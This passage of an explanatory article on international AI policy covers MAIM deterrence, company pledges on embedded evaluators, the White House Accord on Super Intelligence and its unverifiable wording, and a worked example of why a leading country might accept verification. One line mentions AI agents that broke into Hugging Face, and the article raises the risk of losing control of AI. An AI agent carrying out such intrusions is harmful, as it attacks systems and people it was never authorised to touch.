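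Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to prevent this by making the situation more predictable. They suggest spelling out how rivals would escalate, building large data centres away from cities, and using AI to help inspect projects without revealing secrets. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose, since it restricted missile defences so that each superpower remained exposed to the other's weapons. Governments could use satellites to watch for large missile defences, but it would be much harder to check that a rival had not secretly protected its data centres, so MAIM would work best alongside some of the verification it is meant to replace.

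### Promises between companies

AI companies can make promises without waiting for their governments, but they face a similar problem. A company that slows down loses customers to any competitor that only pretends to, and one company's promise cannot prevent this. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 of them asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, on amodo's blog, explains that verification tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

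In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match that commitment.

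An embedded evaluator has an advantage over a visiting inspector because a company cannot wait for the visit to end. Someone who works there every day may hear about a project that appears in no official record. But competitors learn something only if the evaluator can report to them or to the public. They also need to know who pays the evaluator, which projects the evaluator may see, and whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. The pledges apply to two companies, so they provide no information about what a third company or a Chinese laboratory is doing.

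On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes criticism of the accord by a former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord says only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. The former official calls this wording unfalsifiable. A company that carried out no audits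 could still believe that it should, so no inspector could catch it breaking the accord.

The companies say that they "will" meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Anyone could check whether they do, and the meetings might lead to more precise promises. The critic sees some promising ideas in the document, but notes that it does nothing to change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. Better wording would make a violation easier to identify, but somebody would still have to look for it and penalize the company.

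### Why would the leader agree?

All these options require the leading country to give something up. If its government expects a lead in AI to become lasting dominance, it has little reason to warn its rival about large training runs. Daley accepts this, writing that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists" and that the country behind might welcome a warning agreement that the leading country would refuse.

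In the earlier example, warning was worth 8 a year to each side. Suppose a lasting lead would be worth 1,000, and the leader would lower its chance of getting one by one percentage point each year if it declared its training runs. The expected loss is 10 a year, which is more than the 8 it gains from warning, so the leader refuses. Bessent seems to see American policy in similar terms. In November, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

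But the leader does not know whether its lead will last. If it thinks there is only an even chance that any lead in AI can become permanent, the expected loss from declaring its training runs falls to 5 and the agreement is worth having. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If American leaders agreed, they would have more reason to want warning of Chinese projects.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue instead that a country about to win permanent dominance should not count on achieving it, because its rivals would have the strongest possible reason to attack its data centres. This may persuade a leading country that fears sabotage, but one that is confident in its defences has less reason to accept the argument.

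A lead also does not protect a country from accidents with its own AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an American company's models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that methods for controlling AI need more time to catch up, and that the United States and China can work together to help provide it. A leading country worried about losing control of its AI might want to slow down for its own sake, and would find this easier if its closest rival slowed down too.

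IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, so that it can use them later if it chooses. The United States could do this without slowing its AI development, and even a government confident of its lead might prepare them as insurance against being wrong. But a government that expected to win, trusted its defences and thought it could control whatever it built would still have no reason to use them.
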